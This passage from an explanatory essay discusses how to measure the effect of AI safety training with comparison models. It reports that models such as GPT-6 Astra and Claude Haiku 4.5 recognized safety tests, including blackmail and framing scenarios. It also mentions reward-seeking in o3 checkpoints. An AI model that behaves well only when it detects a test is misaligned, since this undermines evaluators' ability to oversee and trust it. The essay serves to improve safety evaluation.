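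The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on test recognition. The same caution applies to the drop from 48% to 0%.

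Developers sometimes discard results because the model recognized the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it recognized the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

A comparison model solves this problem only if the safety method leaves test recognition unchanged. Suppose developers run both models on the same tasks, once with obvious signs of a test and once with the signs removed, and find these invented rates of safe behavior:

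| | Obvious test | Signs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 80% | 78% |
| Model with the safety method | 95% | 82% |
| Improvement | 15 points | 4 points |

The method caused all 15 points of improvement in the obvious test. But 11 of those points depend on the signs that it is a test, so only 4 are likely to carry over to ordinary use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues made a similar check with 16 tests based on real user traffic. Their model beat the comparison model on 14 of them, with an average improvement of 3.6 points. Given the overall average of 9.1, the improvement on the other 37 tests must have averaged about 11.5 points. The model's recognition of artificial tests could explain part of that difference, but the real-traffic tests also covered different behaviors and may have left less room for improvement. Still, the gains on real traffic make it unlikely that the whole effect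 came from spotting artificial prompts.

### The cost of a comparison, and its limits

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. That is more than eight days on 100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Testing a safety method applied later in training takes less compute, because the models with and without it can branch from the same checkpoint. The developer must still repeat all the training after that checkpoint, including any that might erode the safe behavior. Measuring reward-seeking adds to the compute needed, since the coding results alone took 36 rounds of document training per checkpoint.

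One comparison model may not be enough. Suppose identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points on a safety test. The difference between two single runs then has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a 4-point gain could easily be luck. Five runs with the method and five without would cut the margin to about 2.5 points, but would take five times as many training runs. Jagadeesh and colleagues' error bars account for variation between test samples but not between training runs.

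Repeated runs also estimate a method's average effect, but a developer releases only one model. That model may have gained more or less than average, and no one can observe how the same run would have turned out without the method. The average may not apply to the developer's next model either, since the same later training has had very different effects on models with different pretraining.

A comparison model also may not represent what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer would otherwise have used another method that works almost as well, the chosen method adds little, even if it works much better than no method. When a model has two safety methods that prevent the same failures, removing either one may show no effect, as with the two monitors that could each stop a harmful act. The comparison also measures only what a method does, not whether a reward or regulation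 caused the developer to use it. Similarly, a trial of soil fungi can't show whether the forest's owner needed carbon credits to use them.

Outsiders usually can't compare a closed model with a version trained without the safety method. They depend on the developer for results from such a version, which can lead to adverse selection because the developer chooses what to report. They can test the method on open models or compare the released model with others of similar capability, but neither approach reproduces the developer's data and training. Apollo Research could study the o3 checkpoints because it was working with OpenAI. Those checkpoints had no safety training, so the findings show how one training run changed a model's response to graders, but not how much of that change remained in the released o3.
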